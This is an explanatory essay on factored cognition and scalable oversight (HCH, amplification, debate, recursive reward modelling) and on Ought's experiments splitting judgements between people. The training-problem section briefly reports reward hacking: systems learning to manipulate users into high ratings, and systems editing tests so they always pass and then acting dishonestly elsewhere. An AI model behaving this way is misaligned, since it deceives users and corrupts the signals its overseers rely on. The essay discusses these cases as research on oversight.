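# Breaking Complex Judgements into Subquestions for People to Answer, and How Errors Accumulate

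## The idea of a tree of people answering subquestions

Factored cognition is the practice of doing complex thinking as many small, mostly independent tasks. A person who faces a question too hard to answer alone splits it into subquestions and passes them to other people, who may split them again. Each person who splits a question combines the answers they receive and passes the result back to whoever asked. Interest in the practice comes mainly from AI safety research, where several proposals for training AI systems are based on an idealised version of it. In that version, copies of a single person do all the work, and there are as many copies as the question needs.

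A question, its subquestions, their subquestions and so on form a deliberation tree. Each person's task is a node, and a task that someone answers without splitting it further is a leaf. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on factored cognition, gives a small example. Someone who has to multiply 351 by 5019 can ask one helper for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019, then add the results. Addition is the aggregation rule here, which turns the answers to the subquestions into an answer to the question above them. For most questions of interest, nobody can write this rule down in advance, so a person reads the answers and decides.

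### The training problem

Developers training a machine-learning system need some signal of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. In Go, a program can compute who won. For labelling images or driving, a person can demonstrate the task or rate attempts at it. But setting economic policy, securing a large computer network and designing a city's transit system are "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither do them nor take in enough of the facts to judge an attempt. Waiting for the outcome helps little, because the results of a transit design take a decade to appear. Developers therefore tend to use a proxy, and a system that optimises a proxy hard may score well in unwelcome ways. A system that maximises users' reported satisfaction might learn to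 manipulate them into giving high ratings.

Eight years later, the problem remains. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) credit much of the recent progress in AI to tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as numerical problems, formal proofs and code that has to pass tests. Their example of a task without such a check is a research project in quantitative social science. It involves many decisions with more than one defensible choice, and unwritten rules, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then analysing the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the full output very hard to judge directly. Faulty training signals can also teach bad behaviour. In software training environments with small configuration faults, AI systems have learned to edit the tests so that they always pass, and some went on to behave dishonestly in settings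 unrelated to code.

If one person cannot judge such work, perhaps a large, well-organised group with plenty of time could, and a system could learn from its judgements. This approach requires defining the group and finding a reason to treat its judgements as those of a particular person.

### Humans Consulting HCH

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined the idea in a short post in January 2016, later republished on the forum LessWrong as *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In his definition, a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without limit. The
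name HCH is a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Christiano thought this was the best way he knew to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he granted that it had plenty of problems. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, explains the notion as what a person would think about a topic after thinking about it for an arbitrarily long time.

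Two things in the definition remain to be fixed. As the commenter Rafael Harth pointed out under Christiano's post, HCH is really a family of processes with two parameters: which person fills the nodes, and how much time that person has at each. A careful economist with a week per question and a distracted one with five minutes define different trees, and there is no reason to expect the same answers from both. Harth also spelled out an assumption, that time stands still for a person who is waiting for a reply. Otherwise the day of the person at the top would have to contain the days of everybody below. Nobody can build this, since nobody has unlimited copies of a person, and HCH is useful only as something to approximate. (Christiano's post also defines versions in which a prediction algorithm, a reinforcement learner or a market takes the place of the perfect imitation.)

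The process may never produce an answer. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how the recursion ends, since if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, a perfect copy of Hugh will ask the machine too. The commenter Vaniver agreed that if Hugh passes the question on unchanged, the result is an infinite tower of copies, none of which does any work. Hugh can avoid this by answering any question he can and splitting any other into parts, then asking the machine about each part separately and working out his answer from the replies. Kennaway then stated a condition under which the process ends. Hugh may pass on only questions that are "smaller" than his own in some well-ordered sense, meaning that no chain of ever smaller questions can go on forever. Every branch then reaches a leaf after finitely many steps.

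Questions can also loop, with A depending on B, B on C, and C on A. Vaniver suggested that Hugh send down a record of all the questions above, and that a copy who is stuck report back that he made no progress. Without rules like these, the definition has more than one solution, as Christiano acknowledged, and some may be bad.

Kennaway also worried that a process that does end might only give the answer Hugh would have reached unaided, but faster. That would still be very useful for training, since the aim is to obtain judgements that Hugh has no time to reach. It remains uncertain whether many short sittings, by copies of Hugh who share no memory, can achieve as much as one long sitting.

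Vaniver's example of a tree that works is a mathematical conjecture. Hugh, at the top, does not know how to prove it, but he sees that he could if he had three lemmas, A, B and C. He asks the machine for each. The copy who gets A is also stuck and asks for Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy who gets Aa finds a proof and writes it down, which makes Aa a leaf. Once the replies on Ab and Ac are in, the copy working on A has some mixture of proofs, disproofs and undecided cases. He either sends a conclusion about A back to the top or asks for something else. If B and C also split in three, thirteen copies of Hugh take part: one at the top, three below him and nine at the leaves. The copy working on Aa does not need to know the original conjecture. Messages travel only up and down the tree, so copies in distant branches who need the same lemma will each prove it, and a large tree could repeat the same proof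 thousands of times.

### The ten-by-ten tree and strong HCH

Thirteen people amount to an ordinary research group. To get a sense of what a larger tree could do, the commenter cousin_it proposed fixed limits: each person thinks for one day and may ask ten questions, and the tree has ten levels. The top level then holds one person, the next ten, the next a hundred, and the lowest a billion. The total is

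1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111 person-days,

or about three million years of work, nine-tenths of it at the leaves. What, cousin_it asked, is the hardest problem such a tree could solve? Christiano guessed that it was in the ballpark of going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the people could also pass each other pointers to stored material. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day is not enough even to get fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like for people at different levels of the tree. Nobody answered.

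The two of them agreed that three million years of labour is a lot of time to work on physics. The problem is that each piece of the work has to fit into one person's day. The person at the top also has only one day to understand ten answers well enough to combine them. If understanding them takes a month's study of calculus, adding another billion people at the bottom of the tree would not help.

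The pointers in Christiano's guess belong to a stronger version of the process. In plain HCH, which many people call weak HCH, whatever one person learns of another's work has to fit into a question and an answer. Ought notes that a tree of this kind fails even at sorting a list of a million items, because nobody could get the list across to the first person. A pointer is a short label that stands for stored material, and whoever receives it can open it or pass it on unopened. A person who has to summarise a book might see the first few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Strong HCH allows longer exchanges as well. In plain HCH a copy answers once and the consultation is over, whereas in strong HCH a person can put follow-up questions to the same copy, or give somebody else a pointer to that copy. Zhu describes people who talk to each other directly and share an external memory that all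 of them can read and write. (Christiano himself came to use "HCH" for this strong version, which has caused some confusion.)

With pointers, a tree of people can in principle carry out any computation, with each person performing a single step, if everyone already knows which step to take. Sensible people might not find the right steps by themselves.

One reply to the calculus objection relies on shared memory. Zhu considers people who know no calculus and have to work out how to build a rocket, and thinks weak HCH would find this difficult but strong HCH could manage it. Knowledge would accumulate in the memory while the people acted as workers, much like ants in a colony, though Zhu admits to being somewhat confused about the details. But no single person in such a tree would need to understand the rocket, which makes it harder to say in what sense the answer is Hugh's own considered judgement.

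### Amplification, distillation, debate and recursive reward modelling

In *amplification*, a person answers a question with the help of many copies of a model. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which someone has fifteen minutes to answer a question but can hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves, who work so fast that their answers appear at once. In practice, a model replaces these copies. In the procedure Christiano and colleagues describe, the person names a subquestion, the model answers it, and after a fixed number of rounds the person answers the original question. Someone comparing two designs for a transit system might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each. They would then weigh the replies, which takes value judgements as well as facts. Splitting the question does not have to be efficient, because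 the answers of ten copies working together are worth learning from even if they are only ten per cent better than those of one copy alone.

*Distillation* trains a new model to give those answers directly, without the person or the copies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) for the procedure in which a person answers with access to a model M. Developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M), which itself improves as M does. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained in an interview with Daniel Filan that the first model imitates a person doing small tasks. The next imitates a person who has a team of such models, which makes a tree of depth two, and enough rounds should yield one model equivalent to a large HCH tree. The finished model doesn't need to split questions, because the tree was used only to produce training data. In their 2018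 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used the method successfully on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. A hand-written program split the problems, so the results are not evidence of whether people can do so.

*Debate* has a person check one path down the tree instead of assembling all of it. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then decides which of them gave more true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. For example, asked where to go on holiday, one debater says Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this line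 of argument, and nothing about other considerations such as the beaches. The hope is that each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's case, so that a path which ends in a sound claim is evidence about the branches nobody visited. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. Debate is attractive because it uses little human time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many bits of the transcript a judge must inspect, and stresses that the judge only has to decide between competing solutions, without solving the problem.

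*Recursive reward modelling* applies this splitting to evaluation. A reward model learns from a person's feedback to predict how that person would rate an agent's behaviour, and developers use its ratings to train the agent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes doing this in stages, with the agent from each stage helping the person to judge the next. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, for example, reading every draft would take the person too long. An assistant therefore summarises the plot, checks the grammar, traces how the characters develop and assesses the prose, and the person uses these reports to rate the novel. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and the assistant has itself learned from ratings. Leike and colleagues class the method as a form of iterated amplification, meaning repeated rounds of amplifying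 and training. They warn that the person's list of aspects has to be complete, because the agent may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses.

### Three separate questions

All these methods depend on the tree, which could fail in more than one way. One is that it may be impossible to split the judgement. The factored cognition hypothesis is a conjecture about people and questions, that hard judgements can be broken into pieces small enough for one person. Cases like learning calculus in a day cast doubt on it.

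Even if a judgement can be split into subquestions, errors may not stay small. Ought points out that a mistake by the person at the top makes the whole answer wrong, and that a mistake lower down can do the same if whoever uses the reply is careless. Ought also notes that the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of people. Leike and colleagues leave open whether one agent's mistakes grow into larger mistakes in the next.

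Even a tree that splits questions well and keeps its errors small might give answers that are not worth imitating. Christiano saw from the start that the more guarded the person at each node is, the more likely the system is to reflect that person's interests, but the less it can do. He did not claim to know whether a prudent person could make the system both capable and likely to reflect their interests.

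## What makes a judgement decomposable

Ought set out to test the strongest version of the factored cognition hypothesis, in which people can keep splitting any cognitive task into parts until every part is a self-contained and interpretable subtask that takes one person about ten minutes. A subtask is self-contained if somebody who knows nothing about the larger question can do it well. In the example of the mathematical conjecture, the copy of Hugh who proves lemma Aa has such a task. A subtask is interpretable if an outsider can understand both the question and the answer.

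It is important that the time limit is short and that people work in isolation, but the exact number of minutes matters little, and Ought has also used fifteen. Somebody who spends a month on a question builds up an understanding that they never write down. Ought argued in a 2018 talk that this can't happen if nobody has more than fifteen minutes. Everything that led to the answer is then in written messages, which other people can inspect and a model can learn to imitate.

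### Existence, discovery and cost

Some tasks can clearly be broken into subquestions, such as multiplying large numbers or estimating an unknown quantity from upper and lower bounds on its components. A stronger claim is that most tasks can be broken down this way. That might be enough for a training method, provided people could recognise the exceptions in advance.

A task may have a good split that nobody in the tree can find. A tree with pointers can carry out any computation, so a split exists for every task that some program can do, and a tree that fails at such a task has failed to find it. Ought's example of a hard case is a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has picked up concepts and rules of thumb while solving dozens of easier problems. People with fifteen minutes each would have to replace this learning with something explicit, perhaps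 by translating the relevant chapters into a large web of linked statements and then asking which statements follow from which. The speaker admitted that it was not entirely clear how to do that.

Ought's main suggestion is to use the tree of subquestions to look for ways to split a problem. The person at the top first asks, "What approach should we take to this problem?", and then asks somebody else to carry out the approach they get back. A larger budget for the first question can improve the approach a great deal, and people can also ask how best to search for approaches. But searching for approaches is also a cognitive task that somebody has to split.

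A split can also exist, and be known, and cost far too much. Ought considers how people might judge whether one sentence contradicts another in a language that none of them speaks. They could work out the meaning of each sentence from the meanings of its parts, for every way of cutting it into two phrases, then cut those phrases in turn. Suppose that every phrase gets a fresh question each time it turns up. A sentence of n words then takes 3ⁿ⁻¹ questions, which for twenty words comes to

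3¹⁹ = 1,162,261,467,

or about 22,000 years of work at ten minutes each. Helpers who could look up earlier answers would need only 210 questions, one for each distinct run of words, although deciding how two meanings combine would take many further tasks.

Ought accepts splits that create far too many questions for people to answer, because distillation is meant to replace the tree. If a model answered nine in ten of the questions in the example above, more than a hundred million would still remain, so the model has to replace whole subtrees. It also has to learn to do this from a manageable number of examples, a problem the talk set aside.

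All this makes it very hard to refute the claim that a split exists. If a few dozen people working short shifts fail to solve a problem, they have not found a practical split, but a defender of the hypothesis can always answer that they would have found one with a larger tree. Training therefore depends on a stronger claim, that ordinary people in the tree can find the split and that a model can learn from the part of the tree that is practical to run.

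### When a split is correct

Li and colleagues define a correct split exactly, for questions with a yes-or-no answer. Write L(x) for the right answer to question x, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A split replaces x with subquestions y₁ to y_q. The aggregation rule M takes the question, the subquestions and a list of answers z₁ to z_q. It may reject the split altogether. If it accepts the split, then it has to satisfy

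M(x, y, z) = L(x) whenever zᵢ = L(yᵢ) for every i.

The rule must return the right answer whenever all the subanswers are right. It may reject valid splits that are hard to check, as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones. Li and colleagues also assume that the rule is simple and that everyone agrees on it beforehand. One such rule accepts a claim only if every subclaim holds. Another uses a majority, so a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of the published papers in the field are correct and support it.

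A Hugh can meet this condition uselessly by passing his question on unchanged and repeating the reply, since a right reply gives a right answer. The definition of a whole tree rules this out by requiring that the splitting stop after d levels and that a single human judgement settle each leaf. A question is decomposable in this sense if it has such a tree in which every split is correct. Reading the entire tree takes q^d judgements, which is a billion for cousin_it's tree.

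The condition applies only when all the subanswers are right. Two rules can both satisfy it but behave quite differently when a few subanswers are wrong. The later discussion of sensitivity covers this. The condition also assumes that L(x) exists, meaning there is a right answer for the rule to return.

For evaluations, this condition explains why Leike and colleagues want the list of aspects to be exhaustive. In another of their examples, one system does experiments and writes a research paper, and a second reviews whether the experiments were done correctly, whether the paper is clear, interesting and novel, and whether it reflects the findings accurately. Suppose the second system answers all of these questions correctly, but nobody asks how many analyses the first system ran before choosing one to publish. The paper may pass every check and still be worthless. If so, the split was not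 correct under the definition, because right subanswers led to a wrong verdict.

An omission of this kind does more harm in training than in ordinary reviewing. Most human researchers have some interest in honest statistics whether or not a referee checks, so a referee who forgets to check will often do little harm. But if running hundreds of analyses makes papers more interesting and more novel, training a system only on the ratings will push it towards doing so. Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose the list of aspects and another name what is missing, or judging the list by real-world outcomes. A critic can help with omissions that the person recognises once they are pointed out. Outcomes can come too late, as with the transit system.

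### Subquestions that hide complexity

A split can be correct and still give the person at the top too much to read. Rafael Harth, whose comments on HCH came up earlier, distinguishes a good subquestion from a mere share of the work by whether the result can be passed on briefly. Suppose a chess player thinks about a position for an hour. She comes away with ideas about several moves, a few cleared-up confusions and a feel for the position, which she can't convey briefly. Suppose instead that she spends the hour on whether to move her bishop to e5. She may think just as hard, but if the move loses by force, others only need to know that it is terrible.

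Harth judges a subquestion by the length of its answer, counting only the information that the larger question needs. A good subquestion can take a great deal of work to answer, but the person who asked sees only the short answer. Harth compares this to a 900,000-line software project divided among three teams. If each team needs only a brief description of how its part connects to the others, writing its 300,000 lines is hardly more difficult than writing a separate program of that size. Without such a division, every line is harder to write because it may interact with any other.

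One commenter objected that some splits work well even though their answers are long. If the task is to compute two long strings of digits and compare them position by position, computing each string is a good subquestion, because the comparison requires no understanding of either. Harth replied that one could instead ask for the first and second halves of the final result, which would halve the length of each answer, but he took the objection seriously. Perhaps the better measure is how much the person combining the answers must take in. A long string behind a pointer takes that person almost no effort, whereas a long explanation that they must understand may use up their whole ten minutes.

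On this account, the textbook problem is hard because the first half of a textbook leaves the reader with an ability that one person can't pass to another in a short statement. Harth also granted that people often cannot split a topic well until they have thought about it for a long time. Programmers who divide a project into three parts have usually written similar software before, but in a deliberation tree the person who chooses the split has no more time than anybody else.

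### What ideal debaters could settle

In debate, the AI systems split up the question, so the person's cleverness matters less. Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them, to work out which questions a judge of limited power could settle if the debaters played perfectly. They replace the human judge with a program that has to finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.

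If this judge answers questions alone, it can handle the class P. If one system proposes a solution and the judge checks it, the judge can handle NP. For example, finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once may take an enormous time, but checking a proposed route is quick. If an opponent may attack the solution, the judge can handle harder questions, and each further exchange extends the range again. When the number of exchanges may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

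A three-move game shows why. Alice moves left or right, then Bob does, then Alice does again. The table gives the winner at each of the eight endings.

| Alice's first move | Bob's reply | If Alice then moves left | If Alice then moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Alice wins | Bob wins |
| Left | Right | Bob wins | Bob wins |
| Right | Left | Bob wins | Alice wins |
| Right | Right | Alice wins | Bob wins |

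The claim that Alice can force a win is true, even though she wins at only three of the eight endings. If she opens on the left, Bob can reply on the right and win whatever she does next, but if she opens on the right, she has a winning move after either reply. Working this out took the whole table. A judge who cannot analyse the table can instead let two perfect players play once and look at the ending they reach. Alice opens on the right and wins. If Bob won at both endings in the bottom row, the claim would be false, and a perfect Bob would win whichever way Alice opened. The result of a single game between perfect players therefore matches the truth about the entire tree. The judge would still look at only one ending if the game had forty moves instead of three, and so more than a trillion endings.

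A debate about a split has the same form. Alice chooses how to split her claim, Bob chooses which subclaim to attack, and Alice splits that one. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes, shown here with small numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to say how many are below 50 and how many are from 50 to 99, and her two figures must add up to 26. The true figures are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice divides that range in two, and after at most seven rounds they disagree about a single number. If Alice ends up claiming that 95 is prime, the judge can check by dividing it by five. The judge's only other task is to check that Alice's figures add up in each round.

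Irving and colleagues point out that even a long chain of reasoning with no obvious branches can take this form. Alice states where the argument stands at its halfway point, Bob picks the half that contains the mistake, and they repeat the process on that half. Twenty rounds are enough for a million steps. This works only if Alice can describe each halfway point briefly, which is broadly consistent with Harth's account.

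A short description can cause problems if it is ambiguous. Suppose Alice claims there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four. She says that three lie between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. When challenged on the lower range, she lists 2, 3 and 5, and when challenged on the upper range, she lists 5 and 7. Each reply is defensible by itself, and a judge who hears only one will not notice that she counts 5 twice. Bob could resolve this ambiguity with one question, but a debate about something too large to describe in full may involve far too many ambiguities to settle one at a time.

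Researchers at OpenAI later added a rule for such cases, called cross-examination. Bob may question a copy of Alice from an earlier point in the debate, which does not know which range he will attack. If the copy assigns 5 to the lower range, he attacks the upper one, and vice versa. If copies of Alice disagree, he shows the judge the contradiction. The rule in effect commits Alice at the outset to every detail of her position, including details nobody will ever read. In theory it extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class in which the proof of a correct answer may be exponentially long.

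These results depend on strong assumptions, and Irving and colleagues call them "analogies only". The debaters have unlimited computing power, which Bob needs because he has to know which of Alice's figures is false. Li and colleagues note that finding the flawed part may be far harder than producing the split, a serious obstacle for any real system. Unlike a person, the judge is a program that never makes a mistake within its limits. The question also has to be in formal terms from the start, with a definite test for who has won at each possible end of the debate. Nobody knows how to write such a test for where to go on holiday. The judge must also be able to trust whatever the debaters reveal. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin that nobody ever uncovers, which makes it pointless to debate whether it landed heads.

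Harth describes the same ideal without using complexity classes. The description starts with all the statements that a particular judge can verify directly. It then adds every statement that those fully explain, then every statement that the enlarged set explains, and so on. Harth proved that an honest debater who plays perfectly can establish an answer exactly when it appears somewhere in this sequence. The theorem does not settle whether a dishonest debater could also win. HCH has no such guarantee, because the tree may fail even when an easy explanation exists, since a person has to think of it.

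### A proof, a policy and a question of tone

Mathematical proof fits the definitions best, but the question still needs careful wording. In Vaniver's example, the rule accepts the conjecture if lemmas A, B and C all hold. Somebody also has to check that the lemmas together imply the conjecture, because all three could be true and the conjecture still false. This step is easy to leave out. If C is false, the rule returns "no", although the conjecture may be true for some other reason. The split is therefore correct for the question "Is this proof sound?", since one false lemma makes the proof unsound, but incorrect for the question "Is the conjecture true?" Checking a finished argument divides well into subquestions, but most of the difficulty lies in finding the lemmas.

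A contested policy choice may have no single right answer. When a city considers charging people to drive into the centre, some of the subquestions are factual, such as how far traffic would fall, which households would pay most, and how many night workers have no bus home. Two councillors could agree on all the answers and still vote differently, because one cares more about clean air and the other about the cost to poor drivers. If both votes are reasonable, there is no single L(x) for an aggregation rule to return. The two sides also can't agree on a rule beforehand, because their disagreement is about which rule to use.

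HCH avoids this by choosing a person, Hugh, and defining the right answer as what he would conclude. His own weighing of the replies serves as the rule. He could try to delegate the weighing as well, and ask how many minutes of an average commuter's time are worth five pounds to a driver on a low wage. But a copy of Hugh who doesn't know the larger question may think about shopping trips, and may give a different figure if told about the night workers. To get the answer he wants, Hugh has to pass down much of the context, so the subtask is no longer self-contained. For this kind of question, the tree can be a good way to collect facts and arguments, but the person at the top still makes the final judgement.

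Judgements of taste and tone may not be recoverable from reports on a work's parts. Suppose that two novels receive identical reports on plot, grammar, characters and prose, but one is moving and the other is dull. A person who sees only the reports has to give both the same rating, so no rule for combining the reports can rate both correctly. The problem disappears if the person can also read the work. Someone deciding whether a letter of condolence sounds cold, for example, can read it in two minutes and answer directly, so the question is a leaf. The difficulty remains for works too long to read at a node, and these are the works for which Leike and colleagues proposed the reports.

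One remedy is to ask readers for more reports. A joke in chapter 31 may depend on a setup in chapter 3, so readers might compare every pair of chapters, which would take 780 comparisons for a forty-chapter novel. Checking for effects that depend on three chapters would take 9,880, and readers using either method would still miss a gradual change of mood over the whole book. An experienced editor might know some better subquestions, but would probably have learned them by reading many whole novels.

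## Experiments on splitting judgements between people

Ought ran the most direct tests of factored cognition with people in 2018 and 2019. The early tests divided a whole task among volunteers, while later ones divided only the checking of an answer. Forecasting researchers had studied a simpler kind of splitting since the 1970s, in which one person estimates the parts of a quantity and the estimates are combined arithmetically.

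### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, Ought asked volunteers to write programs in relay. The first player received a problem from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that call for a short program, and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Each new player then took over both for ten minutes, until someone computed the right answer, which the website can confirm. One of the easier problems asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Ought didn't require players to build a tree of subquestions, because it wanted to see how they would divide the work on their own.

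The experiment drew 103 volunteer programmers, who started 40 problems, worked for about 48 hours in total and solved four. Ought estimated that one of them working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per problem. The average of twelve hours per solution is high mainly because most of the time went into problems that nobody finished. The average problem received 72 minutes of work, which is within the range for one person. However, 15 of the 40 had five players or fewer and so received at most 50 minutes, some of which each new player spent reading. The low success rate therefore partly reflects a shortage of players.

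One relay solved a problem called Prize Strings in three turns. Some of the relays counted as failures came close to a correct answer. On a problem called A Scoop of Blancmange, the answer after thirteen turns was wrong only in about the eighth decimal place.

The longest relay had plenty of players but still failed. The task, Pandigital Step Numbers, was to count the numbers that contain every digit and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one. Forty-one people worked on it for up to 410 minutes in total, more than four times Ought's highest estimate for one person. They made good progress, but the code had a mistake. The program recorded which digits a number had used so far, and one line wrongly marked the first digit as unused. The mistake was still there when the last player finished. To find it, a player had to understand the problem, the method and the code within ten minutes.

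One player later recalled opening documents ten pages long with no clear next step, and sometimes spending the whole turn reading. The best turns came when an earlier player had left a small, definite job. For one problem, the job was to write a fast test of whether a number is prime, which a programmer can do in ten minutes without knowing what the test is for. That makes it a self-contained subtask in the sense defined earlier, which looking for a bug usually isn't.

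Ought drew no firm conclusion from the relay, though critics have since cited it as evidence against factored cognition. In a progress report, Ought (2018) explained that players varied a lot in skill and that some could not have solved these problems alone either, so it was hard to attribute a failure to splitting the work. Newcomers also needed several turns to learn that the group does better when each person makes the next person's work easier instead of rushing ahead. Players who didn't know each other could not be confident that the code they inherited was sound. Ought later concluded only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players on problems of this kind. It said "probably" because it had not rigorously compared relay with people working alone.

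### Reading questions in a tree

In November and December 2018, Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions with Mosaic, an app that does enforce a tree. Each session had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, usually with 90 seconds at each node. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours, or about twelve times as long, so the groups finished only a few.

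Ought thought its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more time. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It also came to suspect that the 90-second limit was making the problems unnecessarily hard, because people acted frantically. Limiting how many characters a person could read and write, for instance to 400, seemed a better way to keep the pieces small.

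In March 2019 Ought switched from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Any interesting task had needed an extremely large tree of subtasks, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Also, if experts or AI systems can already produce good answers, there is no need to produce them again by splitting.

The new experiments used music reviews from the website Pitchfork. A judge had to decide what a reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other a false but plausible one, and neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six follow-up questions. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge then decided which answer was honest, asking further questions if necessary.

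These trees grew too large as well. In an extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months, and the top-level question still had no answer. Ought then let the two experts agree on a single path through the tree and concede the rest, which makes the procedure similar to debate.

Ought had expected good ways of splitting questions to emerge as people tried to win. But most of the strategies players invented were specific to this game's rules, and Ought's own staff also found it difficult to devise good ones. Christiano and William Saunders suggested always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use to choose between their answers, and then following it. This is close to Ought's earlier suggestion of using the tree to look for splits. Ought thought that no single strategy was sufficient, and acknowledged that it had not yet shown that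 the method works reliably. The trouble players and staff had is some evidence that finding a way to split a question is very difficult, at least for people who work on it only occasionally.

Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or passage and chose the wrong answer, which could let a dishonest expert win. Ought therefore began giving the same subtask to several people and combining their judgements.

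### Judging an argument one step at a time

In January 2020 Ought published *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which reports its most detailed experiment. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90 per cent sure that the claim was true, or at least 90 per cent sure that it was false. The expert then built a case for the claim out of subclaims, each supported by quotes from the review. A different expert picked quotes that undermined the case.

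Each judge saw a single step, without the review. For example, a judge might see one subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimate how likely the subclaim was to be true. At the top of the tree, a judge saw the subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all of them were true.

Ought combined these estimates with a weakest-link rule, which accepts a conclusion only if every step beneath it passes. At least four people judged each step, and it passed if the estimate at a chosen percentile of their ranked estimates exceeded a chosen threshold. The 50th percentile is the middle estimate, and the 25th is a more sceptical one.

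The analysis covers 2,722 judgements on 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Each tree had three versions. At depth 0 judges saw only the claim, at depth 1 they saw the claim with quotes, and at depth 2 they judged the full case, which had about four steps. In the table, accuracy is the share of all claims that the method classified correctly, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted. Ought cared most about precision because it wanted to avoid accepting false claims.

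| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |

(The counts for depths 0 and 1 include two more trees that Ought had built.)

Rejecting every claim would give an accuracy of 0.51, so the figure for depth 0 is close to what one can get without any judgement. When participants guessed from the claim alone, they were right about 20 of 51 claims. The quotes clearly helped. The extra level of subclaims made hardly any difference, as judges accepted one more true claim and one fewer false claim. Some judges at depth 2 also had more text than those at depth 1.

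Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to get the highest recall with a precision above 0.8. The results swing a good deal with these choices:

| Settings at depth 2 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile, threshold 29% | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 25th percentile, threshold 50% | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 50th percentile, threshold 75% | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

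The best settings at depth 2 were the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23 per cent. With seven or eight estimates per step, the 1st percentile is almost the lowest estimate, so one very sceptical judge could make a step fail, and the whole claim was then rejected. An average tree had about 32 estimates, and nearly all of them had to be above 23 per cent for the claim to be accepted. This helps to explain why the method rejected most of the true claims. A step was also more likely to fail if more people judged it, and Ought had not fixed the number of judges per step.

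The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to believe what they read. On most steps, they gave the claim on average a more than 50 per cent chance of being true, even when the expert had deliberately written a false one.

To study the mistakes one by one, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent. On its list, the method then accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes described "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". If S is the claim, q the quotes and t the whole review, the difficulty in cases like this is that

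P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The claim seems fairly likely from the quotes alone, but the rest of the review makes it very unlikely. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of whom is a college graduate. The evidence for this was hard to quote briefly, and the rebuttal was limited to 200 characters. Ought suggested letting the opposing expert explain what was wrong instead of only quoting.

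The other kind of failure came from indirect or ambiguous evidence, and resembles the problem of tone in the last section. One review has a paragraph about the film's main character, Ruth, who puts up with a racist at the nursing home where she works, a man whose truck spews smoke in traffic, and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book, until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole is positive about the film, but no single sentence conveys much about the film's quality, so an expert who wants to show that the reviewer admired it has no good line to quote. Such evidence contributed to six of the twelve wrong rejections. Ought expected larger trees to help with these cases, but did not test this.

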